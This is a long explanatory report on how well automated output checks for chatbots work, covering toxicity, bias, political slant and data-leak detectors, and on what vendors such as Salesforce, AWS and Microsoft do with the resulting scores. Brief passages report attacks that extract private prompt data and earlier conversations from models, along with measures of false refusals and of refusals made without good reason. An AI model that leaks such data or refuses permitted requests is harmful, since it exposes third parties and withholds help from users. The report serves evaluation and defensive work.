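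Toxicity scorers miss some harmful statements because they are worded politely. Maiorova and Hadi P also found that "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" received a toxicity score of only 0.0005. In Hu's tests, OLMo did not flag the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word. Lowering the threshold does not always help. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers compared Perspective with human labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Politely expressed stereotypes are a related problem for bias scores.

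### Languages other than English

The same threshold can be too strict in one language and too lenient in another. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. At a threshold of 0.7, the Hindi insult would pass, and some harmless German text might be flagged.

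Newer guards don't necessarily solve this. Google generated ShieldGemma's synthetic training data in English only, Reflection intends Iris for English, and all of Safety-Flag is in English. The false alarm and miss rates above may therefore not hold for a chatbot that answers in Hindi. Meta tested Llama Guard 3 in several languages, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much the guard reduced violations and increased false refusals in each. A company needs this kind of breakdown before it sets a threshold for each language.

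### One public standard or many policies

A single public classifier lets researchers compare models from different companies and lets outsiders check a company's claims. If every developer scores its own model under its own policy, a lower toxicity rate may reflect only a more permissive policy. Hartmann and colleagues also object that guard models let whoever writes the prompt define harm, and that developers track changes to prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective.

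People don't share one standard for toxicity. *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021) surveyed 17,280 raters and found some disagreement on 85% of comments. Tuning a classifier to individual raters made it more accurate. Companies' policies differ too. Before testing Iris on public benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues had two language models compare the existing labels with Reflection's policy. Both models flagged a conflict between the label and the policy for 16.2% of responses. A classifier that followed Reflection's policy perfectly would lose points on those responses.

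Not every guard model can adopt a new policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested guard models on posts from the social network Bluesky and noted that Llama Guard 4 automatically applied the policy it was trained on. Another model, Shieldstral, could take Bluesky's policy as input and answer a separate question about each of ten types of harm.

Comparing models over several years requires a public classifier whose version never changes, and Perspective did not meet this requirement. For checking outputs, a classifier that follows the company's policy is better, because a warning about something the company permits is a false alarm. Ovalle and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on a labelled sample of the company's own conversations. If the company also published its policy, the classifier's version and the threshold, outsiders could repeat the test.

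### What agreement with raters cannot establish

A classifier that matches its raters perfectly also reproduces their biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a study that measured annotators' racist beliefs. Annotators with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as toxic less often and African American English as toxic more often. A classifier trained on their labels could have no calibration error on a test set they also labelled.

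The average label also depends heavily on who rates the text. In the study by Vidgen and colleagues, all five annotators had the same definition and at least eight weeks of training and practice, but one labelled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another labelled 103.

Agreement between AI judges is no more reliable. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel a sample of Safety-Flag's items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.91 for agreement with each other on the Aegis items, but only 0.68 and 0.61 for agreement with the official labels. Either those labels contain many mistakes, or the two models share a view of harm that differs from the original labellers' view.

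Ratings also don't show how a text affects its readers. Perspective's definition of toxicity refers to comments that make people leave, but its raters only judged the text, and nobody recorded whether readers left. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, the opposite of what the definition would suggest. Researchers have to observe users to find out whether a flagged response harms them or whether a warning protects them.

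## Tests of bias scores

An output check can flag a single reply that demeans a group, although current detectors raise many false alarms. Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing replies to different customers, which often takes more responses than a system can generate while a user waits.

### Two salary answers

In an invented example, two applicants with the same record ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job. It tells a man to ask for $80,000 and a woman to ask for $76,000, 5% less. Both figures are within the normal range for the job and both answers are polite, so a check that scores only the answer given to the woman would find nothing to flag.

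Even someone who read both answers couldn't be sure that gender made the difference, because a chatbot may suggest different figures when the same person asks twice. Suppose its figures for one applicant have a standard deviation of 8%. The number of answers needed from each group to detect a gap is roughly:

**15.7 × (standard deviation / gap)²**

For a 5% gap, that is 15.7 × (8/5)², or about 40 answers for men and 40 for women. The formula allows a 5% chance of finding a gap that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one.

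### Scoring one response

The cheapest method is to run the response through a classifier or judge model set up to detect stereotypes and demeaning statements. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) uses a judge prompt with a scale from 0 to 5. A response gets 1 if it acknowledges a stereotype without reinforcing it, 3 if it is clearly biased, and 4 or 5 if it is explicitly derogatory or strongly stereotypical.

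*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes-or-no label instead. A response counts as biased if it endorses a stereotype or indirectly validates one, but not if it mentions a stereotype only to call it wrong. "Some people think women are bad with money, but that's false" could therefore get a 1 on the first scale and still be labeled unbiased in *DyMT-ESB*.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, collected 46,781 English texts from twelve datasets and tested detectors on just under half of them. They kept the datasets' labels but applied some rules to make them consistent, such as counting bias against Arabs as racial rather than religious. The last column of the table is calculated from their error rates, assuming that 2% of responses are biased.

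| Detector | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Time per text | Precision at 2% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no examples in the prompt | 18% | 44% | 0.31 s | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples in the prompt | 56% | 5% | 0.59 s | 3% |
| RoBERTa-base, trained for the task | 30% | 8% | 0.01 s | 6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, trained for the task | 20% | 7.5% | 0.10 s | 9% |

A check that flagged every response would have a precision of 2%, so a flag from the 70B model is very weak evidence of bias. The two small trained classifiers were faster, and DeBERTa had the best balance of errors. Llama Guard 3 did fairly well on hateful text but caught almost none of the stereotypes about gender and occupation, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. A careers chatbot would probably produce more of these stereotypes than openly hateful text.

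These rates may not hold for chatbots, because about 70% of the test texts were biased and many were social media posts or sentences written from templates. The trained classifiers also learned from the same twelve datasets that supplied the test, which can raise their scores. In *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025), a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset correctly classified about 90% of other ToxiGen texts, but only 41% to 60% of texts from four other datasets.

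*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) checked two guard models against one graduate student's labels for 400 model responses, 31% of which the student judged unsafe. When Llama Guard 3 flagged a response, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 93% for Qwen3Guard. The published figures imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 68% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, while Qwen3Guard caught about 53% and wrongly flagged 2%. At those rates, if only 2% of responses were unsafe, about 9% of Llama Guard 3's flags and 36% of Qwen3Guard's would be correct. The sample deliberately included many responses on which Llama Guard's verdict had changed after the responding model was compressed, so its errors may be less common on ordinary traffic.

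Typing errors can also produce false alarms. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four judge models whether each of 3,822 responses favoured one of two people or neither. They then added typos and slang and dropped punctuation, all at a realistic level, and asked again. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 changed about 2% of their verdicts, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 12%. Across the four judges combined, verdicts changed significantly more often from "neither" to one of the two people than the other way. Chatbots seldom make typos, but the problem could arise when a chatbot quotes a customer's message. The test did not check whether the verdicts were correct.

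### Asking again under another name

A counterfactual check changes the user's name or group, generates a second response and compares it with the first. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model as fair if its output stays the same whenever two inputs differ only in a sensitive attribute. In the salary example, the system would resubmit the woman's question under a man's name and compare the figures.

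*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used this method in 2024 to study whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. The researchers took the first message of a real conversation, generated responses with different names stored in the chatbot's memory, and had GPT-4o judge each pair without knowing which name had produced which response. Earlier, when they told GPT-4o which group each response was for, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often gave the same verdict after they swapped the labels.

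One of their examples shows why a single comparison is unreliable. "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Asked for simple ECE projects, ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time to a user named Ashley, but only 5% of the time to one named Anthony. If a system regenerated Ashley's answer once with the name changed to Anthony, both answers would be about the same subject half the time (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95), and the check would miss the difference.

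A single comparison can also raise a false alarm. If the name had no effect and every user got education projects half the time, one pair in four would still match the stereotype by chance, with education for Ashley and engineering for Anthony. Eloundou and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate of pairs that go the other way:

- **No effect of the name:** 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- **The actual pattern:** 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

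The correction needs many pairs, so it works for a study but not for one live response. Even a single comparison requires a second full response and two calls to the judge to cancel out any effect of order. The system also needs to know something about the user's group. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats.

Because the check changes only the name in the message, it misses unequal treatment that depends on how people write, including any sensitivity to dialect like that of the toxicity classifiers. It also passes a response that demeans a third group if both users get the same insult.

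A system could avoid regenerating answers by comparing each new case with similar earlier ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) presents monitors that do this for automated decisions, and proposes a future version for spam filters that would warn the user when similar texts had been classified differently. A system that checks salary advice would have to rule out legitimate reasons for a difference, such as jobs being in different cities.

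### Auditing many responses

An audit collects many responses, records the group involved in each one, and tests whether the results differ between groups by more than chance. It adds no delay for users because it can run separately from the chatbot. It could support a standing notice but not warnings on individual answers, because it measures the model's behaviour overall.

Audits can also run continuously. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of a system's bias after each observed event. The method suits decisions such as loan approvals better than free text, which someone must first convert into countable outcomes.

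OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that users' names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall and up to about 1% in some domains on older models. Requests to write a story had the highest rate. Response quality did not differ measurably between groups. The models in the study are now several generations old.

Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels for that audit with the judgments of crowd workers. The ratings agreed in direction 90% of the time for gender, but only 74% for comparisons of Black and White names, 68% for Asian and White names, and 42% for Hispanic and White names, so the audit's figures for race are much less certain than those for gender. The audit also used only the first message of each conversation, which may understate bias. When Hida and colleagues ran test conversations of up to ten turns, some models gave their first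 biased response after the fifth turn.

If 0.1% of a chatbot's responses were biased, only about one in 220 flags from DeBERTa, the most precise detector in the table above, would be correct. OpenAI's 0.1%, however, is the rate of stereotyped differences between pairs of responses, after subtracting those expected by chance, and it excludes demeaning statements that every user would see. It is therefore not quite the share of responses that are biased.

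Other audits find patterns that would be invisible in any one text. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion, and left the model to choose the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

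**lift = share of characters with trait B among those with trait A / share with trait B among all characters**

If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. They found a link between Jewish characters and financial professions in 12 of the 23 models. A single story about a Jewish banker may be unobjectionable, so there would be no reason to flag it on its own.

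The audit found 1,580 associations, and 247 participants in Britain rated how harmful they were. About 15% of the associations counted as harmful, and every model produced at least 20 of them. The 15% is a share of associations, not of stories. The raters' location also matters because they judged patterns from stories in languages as varied as Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian.

The same problem occurs in models that accept images. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models a picture of the supposed user along with questions unrelated to that person. Every model's answers differed statistically between demographic groups, although proprietary models showed less bias than open ones.

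### Political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue more than another
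- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI based the grading rules on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst score among the older models was 0.138, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers, which were written to illustrate objectivity, also scored above 0.

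OpenAI applied the test to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses include answers about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects. If 1% of responses were about politics, almost 1% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI leaves a key term undefined and that its test does not match its claims about objectivity. As the headline implies, much of the test concerns whether ChatGPT agrees too readily with the user. A model could avoid this and still choose facts that favour one party, though the test's item on one-sided coverage is meant to detect that.

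Anthropic uses a different test, Paired Prompts, which compares a model's answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Simple comparisons of this kind can give different results from OpenAI's rules. A model that enthusiastically endorsed each user's views would treat both sides alike, but OpenAI's grader would mark it down for amplifying those views.

A third approach is to have users judge whether answers are biased. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Perceived slant matters to a company that wants users' trust, but it doesn't establish whether an answer is biased, because people may see slant in an accurate answer they dislike or overlook it in one they agree with.

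### Can one number measure fairness?

The dispute over politics is part of a wider disagreement about which differences are unfair. OpenAI's 2024 study found that users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists. This difference is unfair under the strict counterfactual definition, but it may not be under a definition based on harm, and some users might welcome it.

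A generalisation about a group can be accurate and still be biased. Hida and colleagues don't count factual generalisations as bias unless they unfairly characterise, devalue or restrict a group. Le Jeune and colleagues asked raters separately whether an association was common in reality and whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, since both can be true.

A single score also hides which groups are affected. Hua and colleagues studied models compressed to save memory. Even when overall results looked neutral, bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. In one set of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the total had not changed significantly. Llama Guard 3 labeled those responses, and its errors may have inflated the figure.

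When a judge model combines different harms into one score, the score depends on how severe the model judges each harm to be. The models in the StereoTales audit rated stereotypes about age, religion and income as less harmful than human raters did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it was "difficult to boil harmful stereotypes down into a single number".

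These objections apply more to a general fairness score than to a narrow one with a published definition. Dong and colleagues argue that each application needs precisely defined requirements, and there is some evidence that precision helps. When Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o written rules for judging bias, its accuracy on one set of Reddit comments rose from 54% to 75%. On another dataset, its wrong flags fell from 40.4% to 5.6%. Using their own written definition, Hida and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was 0.76 among three human annotators and 0.70 between the annotators' majority and the judge model. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, however, so outsiders might agree less. Agreement also shows only that people can apply a definition consistently, and others may still reject the definition.

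For the refund chatbot, a useful definition of fairness might be that refund terms stay the same when only the customer's name changes. Before each release, the airline could replay a large set of past questions under different names and compare every answer with its policy. A passing result would justify the claim that refund terms did not vary by name in testing, but not a "fair" label on each answer, because the test does not cover tone, dialect or how much help each customer gets.

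## Tests of data-leak detectors

Data-leak detectors are good at finding email addresses, phone numbers and other data with a regular format, at least in major European languages. They are worse at finding names and street addresses, and they often can't determine from the text alone whether the reader is entitled to see the data. Unlike most errors, leaks often harm someone other than the reader, so a warning to the reader may come too late and miss the person harmed.

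### Where leaked data comes from

| Kind of leak | Example from a refund chatbot | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data memorised in training | A stranger's phone number from an old web page | Patterns and a way to recognise names |
| Data from company documents | An employee's salary from a retrieved file | The customer's access rights |
| Data from another user or session | The previous customer's booking | A record of whose data it is |
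| Secrets | The access key for the booking system | Known key formats |
| Long copied passages | Several paragraphs of a news article | An index of known text |

The best protection for company documents and other users' data is to restrict which files the chatbot can retrieve, before any output check. A chatbot that retrieves only files the customer may open can't leak a salary from any other file. Access rules don't protect memorised data, because it is stored in the model's weights.

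### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detectors search for text with a particular format. The rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, part of the documentation for its data-protection software, looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a checksum designed to catch typing errors:

1. Starting from the second digit from the right, double every other digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
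3. Add up all the digits, including those that were not doubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For 4111 1111 1111 1111, doubling turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit makes the checksum total a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit number passes one time in ten. If an airline used random 16-digit booking numbers, a check of only length and checksum would wrongly flag a tenth of them as card numbers. Many detectors therefore also look for nearby words such as "card" or "payment".

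A checksum can also make a detector miss leaks, because it can't be applied when a response reveals only the last four digits of a card. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco that flags any number the text presents as a card number, even if it would fail the checksum, and leaves the checksum to a later step.

Checksums may also distort benchmarks. *PIIBench* (2026) reports that Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source detector, found none of the 23 card numbers in its test. Presidio requires card numbers to have a valid checksum, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*. People who write test data may invent numbers that fail this check. One invented card number, which Hsu and Berlin quote from another benchmark, fails it.

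### Named-entity recognisers

Names don't have a fixed format, so detectors find them with a named-entity recogniser. The recogniser is a model trained on labelled text to label each token as part of a name, a place or something else, based partly on the surrounding words. Neighbouring tokens with the same label form a span, which the system can flag or replace. Presidio uses fixed patterns for structured data and a recogniser for names (*Mind the Gap*, 2026).

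Newer detectors use one model to find both secrets and other private data. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels eight types of private data, including secrets. Hsu and Berlin's detector has two classifiers. One decides which of 12 types appear in the text, and the other marks where they are. The system keeps a mark only if the first classifier also found that type, which lets the second use a lower threshold without raising as many false alarms.

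These models depend heavily on nearby words. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on phone numbers with and without a phrase such as "This is my home landline number". The filter caught 92% of the numbers when the phrase came before them, 57% when it came after and 32% when there was no phrase.

### Access keys

An access key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. Some companies give their keys a recognisable format, but other keys look like any random string. Detectors search for known formats, for words such as "token", and for strings that look too random to be ordinary text. Sample keys in programming tutorials look much like real ones, so *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of chat logs, used a second classifier to remove placeholders after a pattern search had picked out 1,380 conversations.

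*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on web applications. The best had a precision of 86.3% and caught 77.8% of the secrets. Another had a precision of 78.4% but caught only 20.6%. On a different set of program files, Privacy Filter caught 96.5% of the text belonging to secrets, with a precision of 75%. Precision might be lower for a coding assistant, which often writes sample keys.

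### Copied text

A system that detects copying needs an index of the text that a model might copy. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that matches a model's output against the trillions of tokens in its training data. Its index lists every position in that data, sorted by the text that follows. The sorting lets the tool find a phrase without scanning all the data, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The tool starts at each token of the output, finds the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training data, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

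Commercial systems set a minimum length for matching text. GitHub compares each suggestion from its coding assistant, Copilot, along with the surrounding code, against an index of public code in stretches of about 150 characters. It says that typically less than 1% of suggestions match. A Microsoft service sets the minimum at 200 characters for news articles and 11 words for song lyrics. A shorter minimum catches more copying but also flags more stock phrases.

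An index becomes outdated as people publish new work. GitHub refreshes its index every few months, while the one behind Microsoft's code check only goes up to April 2023. A check against either index would miss a passage from the airline's private documents.

Filters that look for exact matches also miss copies with small changes, so *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) calls them "necessary but not sufficient". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how often an open model, OLMo 2 32B, could complete Wikipedia passages from their openings in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing the rest. They found that 1.42% of passages were extractable as exact copies and 2.57% when near-copies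 counted too, so about 45% of the extractable passages qualified only because near-copies counted.

### Sanitize Your Responses

Some leaks contain no string that a pattern or index could match. For example, a model may work out someone's age or location from comments that mention neither. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, look for leaks in the model's activations instead. Their system works as the model writes:

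1. After each token, it reads the activations of one of the model's later layers.
2. The first level of a small classifier estimates the probability that the response is leaking private data.
3. The second level identifies the kind of leak, using features from the first.
4. The system averages the first-level probabilities over the last few tokens and interrupts the model if the average exceeds a threshold.
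5. It deletes the latest tokens, which it has held back from the user, and tells the model to continue without the private data.

Averaging in step 4 reduces false alarms. Suppose the window is five tokens long and the threshold is 0.5. If one token scores 0.9 and the other four score 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the model keeps writing. If the scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.78 and the system intervenes. Averaging also delays detection, so the system holds tokens back. If it holds back ten tokens but takes twelve to detect a leak, the user sees the first two.

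Fu and colleagues tested the system on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table gives averages across the models.

| What the attacker tried to obtain | Measure | No protection | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private examples in the model's prompt | Overlap with the private text (0–100) | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| Personal traits implied by someone's comments | Correct guesses | 45.0% | 3.0% |
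| Details from an earlier conversation | Details recovered | 28.8% | 1.7% |

The classifier was about 97% accurate and, for most models, detected a leak within ten tokens. The system added about 2% to generation time and 8% to the wait for the first token. Self-Defend, an earlier method that uses a second copy of the model as a reviewer, prevented leaks nearly as well. But it cut the average score on legitimate questions about the examples from 43.4 to 18.4, while the new system cut it only to 42.0.

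These were deliberate attacks, so the 97% may not hold for accidental leaks in ordinary conversations. Even if it did, many flags would be false alarms because leaks are rare.

### Accuracy by data type and language

Few tests use text written by a model. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six models invented personal data and asked for it back, under a policy against repeating it. They then ran five detectors on the models' reasoning and answers. The last column below averages F1 across data types, giving card and social security numbers nine times the weight of names.

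| Detector | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 41% | 0.63 |
| Simple classifier based on words | 32% | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2, an entity recogniser | 56% | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 49% | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as a judge | 85% | 0.74 |

Claude Opus caught the most leaks, but GLiNER2 did better on the data that mattered most. The results also depended on which model wrote the text. Claude Opus scored a risk-weighted F1 above 0.99 on output from Llama and Mixtral, but only 0.26 on output from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning was longer.

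Most other figures come from synthetic documents and messages. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested OpenAI's detector on English customer-support text. The detector's F1 score was 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for phone numbers and 0.86 for account numbers, but 0.39 for names and 0.30 for street addresses.

To compare languages, Hsu and Berlin set the threshold for each type of data so that a detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured the share of card, social security and tax numbers that the detector caught in a synthetic test set.

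| Language | Hsu and Berlin's detector | NVIDIA's GLiNER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 66% |
| Dutch | 100% | 54% |
| German | 99% | 62% |
| Italian | 98% | 88% |
| French | 98% | 63% |
| Spanish | 97% | 67% |
| Telugu | 65% | 51% |
| Hindi | 65% | 41% |

The table includes only cases where the benchmark's labels agreed with Hsu and Berlin's. The two sets of labels often differed. The benchmark labels "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing else in the sentence suggests a passport. The new detector caught 92% of social security numbers by Hsu and Berlin's labels and 24% by the benchmark's. Its output was the same both times, so a published catch rate means little without the labelling rules.

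Fixed patterns do especially badly on sensitive data. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive data, such as health, religion and criminal offences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77%. Presidio caught 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, and Claude caught 84%.

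### The same phone number, public or private

The refund chatbot might give a customer the phone number of the airline's baggage desk, which the customer probably needs, or an employee's private number, which would be a leak. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags both and lets the company decide what to do. Privacy Filter aims to flag only private numbers, but the response may contain nothing that shows whether a number is private.

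A chatbot can safely show a passenger's private number to that passenger, but showing it to another passenger is a leak. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists the five things that a privacy norm specifies: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes between them.

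An output check needs information from outside the response to tell whether a detail is a leak. If an airline's chatbot gives a phone number, the system could look for it in the airline's public directory and the logged-in customer's record, and redact it if it appears in neither. A lookup won't settle whether a chatbot may repeat a remark about a colleague's illness from a retrieved email. People often disagree about such cases, and *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that a detail suitable for a close friend may be risky to share with a manager.

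A language model could judge the context, but it may judge badly. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to obtain it. The models gave the information to recipients who were entitled to it and needed it, but also to recipients who were not entitled to it.

### Redact or warn

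Suppose the chatbot shows a customer another passenger's home address, with a warning that the response may contain personal data. The warning does not stop the customer from reading the address, and may even draw attention to it. The passenger, who bears the harm, never sees the warning. Redacting the address before the text appears, for example by replacing it with a placeholder, prevents the disclosure.

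This argument holds only if the reader isn't entitled to the data and showing it does the harm. Neither is true when an airline employee asks a model to draft an email to a hotel about a stranded passenger. The employee may see the passenger's phone number, and no leak can occur until the employee sends the email. A warning that the draft contains a phone number therefore comes early enough to prevent a leak, and the employee can probably judge whether the hotel needs the number better than an automated check can. Automatic redaction might remove a detail the hotel needs.

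A warning can also help when a model copies public code. Showing the code reveals nothing private, and the programmer can still deal with any licensing problem before publishing it. GitHub lets users either block suggestions that match public code or see where the code came from and what licence may apply. They can then credit the source or remove the code, though GitHub's documentation gives no figures for how often they do.

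An alert can also limit the damage after a secret has leaked, if it goes to someone who can act on it. The owner of an access key can cancel it and issue a new one, whereas a passenger can't easily change their home address. The chatbot should still redact the key, but the alert should go to the airline's security staff instead of the customer.

Redaction can falsely reassure users when the detector misses something. An employee who sees a placeholder where a phone number was may assume the rest of the draft is safe to send, even if it still contains a street address. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against assuming that text is safe to release because Privacy Filter left it unredacted, and recommend keeping human review for sensitive uses such as medicine and law.

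## What deployed products do with the scores

Companies that sell output checks mostly send the scores to the software that requested the response, or to a log for staff. The person reading the response usually sees only the text or a stock message. Vendors' documentation suggests thresholds for some checks but includes no test results to support them. Consumer chatbots rely mainly on fixed notices. Two recent laws require some companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but not to tell them when an answer scores badly.

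### Salesforce

Salesforce sells software for managing customer relations, some of which drafts emails and replies for employees. In the example in Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, a service agent called Jessica is helping a bank customer who can't upgrade a credit card. The system works in five steps:

1. It replaces the customer's personal data in the prompt with placeholders.
2. It sends the prompt to an outside language model, which drafts a reply.
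3. It scores the draft for toxicity and returns the score to the application that asked for the draft.
4. It puts the personal data back.
5. It shows the draft to Jessica, who can accept, edit or ignore it.

Jessica sees the draft and a link to the help article it is based on, but not the score. A developer could add a step that shows it. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, every response gets a yes-or-no toxicity flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm, and the company using the API decides how to act on them. A "yes" means high confidence that the text is toxic. Text marked "no" may still be toxic, and Salesforce warns that the model can miss harmful language specific to a region.

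Salesforce says the detector combines profanity rules with a small model trained on more than 2.3 million texts, but its description gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud* (Bhonsle, 2024) lists eight categories, including one called "biased" that it does not define.

None of these scores measures accuracy. If the draft gives the wrong minimum credit score for the card, Jessica has to catch the mistake herself. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that in most uses a person check each response for factual errors, bias and toxicity before customers see it. It also states that companies are "ultimately responsible" for what they send.

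The scores also go into an audit store, along with the prompt, the original response and the employee's reaction. Bhonsle explains that the system treats accepting, editing or regenerating a response as feedback, even if the employee never clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An administrator can search the store for, say, every response with a violence score of at least 0.8.

A response can have several pieces of feedback or none, so a simple count of these records may include some responses more than once. An application may also translate a response or split it up before displaying it, so the employee may be reacting to text that differs from what the model wrote.

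### Blocking, rewriting and reporting

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a check that can block responses. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores, one for whether a supplied source supports the response and one for whether the response answers the question. If either score is below its threshold, the system replaces the response with a message that the company using the check wrote in advance. That company can instead turn blocking off and only receive the result, which includes the score, the threshold and the action taken, according to AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*.

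AWS counts a failure on either score as a hallucination. In its example, the source names the capitals of Britain and Japan, and the user asks about Japan. The response "The capital of UK is London" is true and supported by the source, but it would fail the relevance check. A company that treated every blocked response as a false statement would therefore overestimate how often its chatbot made them.

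The default version of the check lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. If the refund chatbot began by offering condolences to a bereaved customer, its score could fall. A newer version is more tolerant, but it can score the same response differently, so AWS advises companies to test their thresholds again when they switch. A company can also accidentally return to the default by updating its settings without specifying the newer version, and the system then applies thresholds chosen for the newer version to the default's scores.

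Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a check that labels a response grounded or ungrounded instead of giving it a score with an adjustable threshold. A slower mode adds an explanation of which parts are ungrounded. Microsoft recommends this mode for development and debugging, so mostly engineers will see the explanations.

An optional Microsoft feature, still in preview, rewrites the response to match the source. In one example, a chatbot gives an interest rate of 5%, the source lists 4.5% as of July 2024, and the system changes the answer to 4.5%. But if the bank has since raised its rate to 5%, the rewrite makes a correct answer wrong, and the customer may never know it was changed. Microsoft advises companies to keep their sources up to date.

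Microsoft also filters hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. These filters sort text by severity rather than by how likely readers are to object to it. By default, they filter medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and responses. For models, a company can choose whether the filter only labels the content or also blocks it.

The instructions for changing the severity setting are confusing. Microsoft says "low" flags everything of low severity and above, which makes it the strictest setting, but labels it "least restrictive". An administrator who chose "high" because it is labeled "most restrictive" would let medium-severity content through.

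If the filter is down or too slow, the system sends the response to the user unchecked and adds an error message to the data the application receives. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers to look for that message. An application that looks only for flags would treat an unchecked response as clean.

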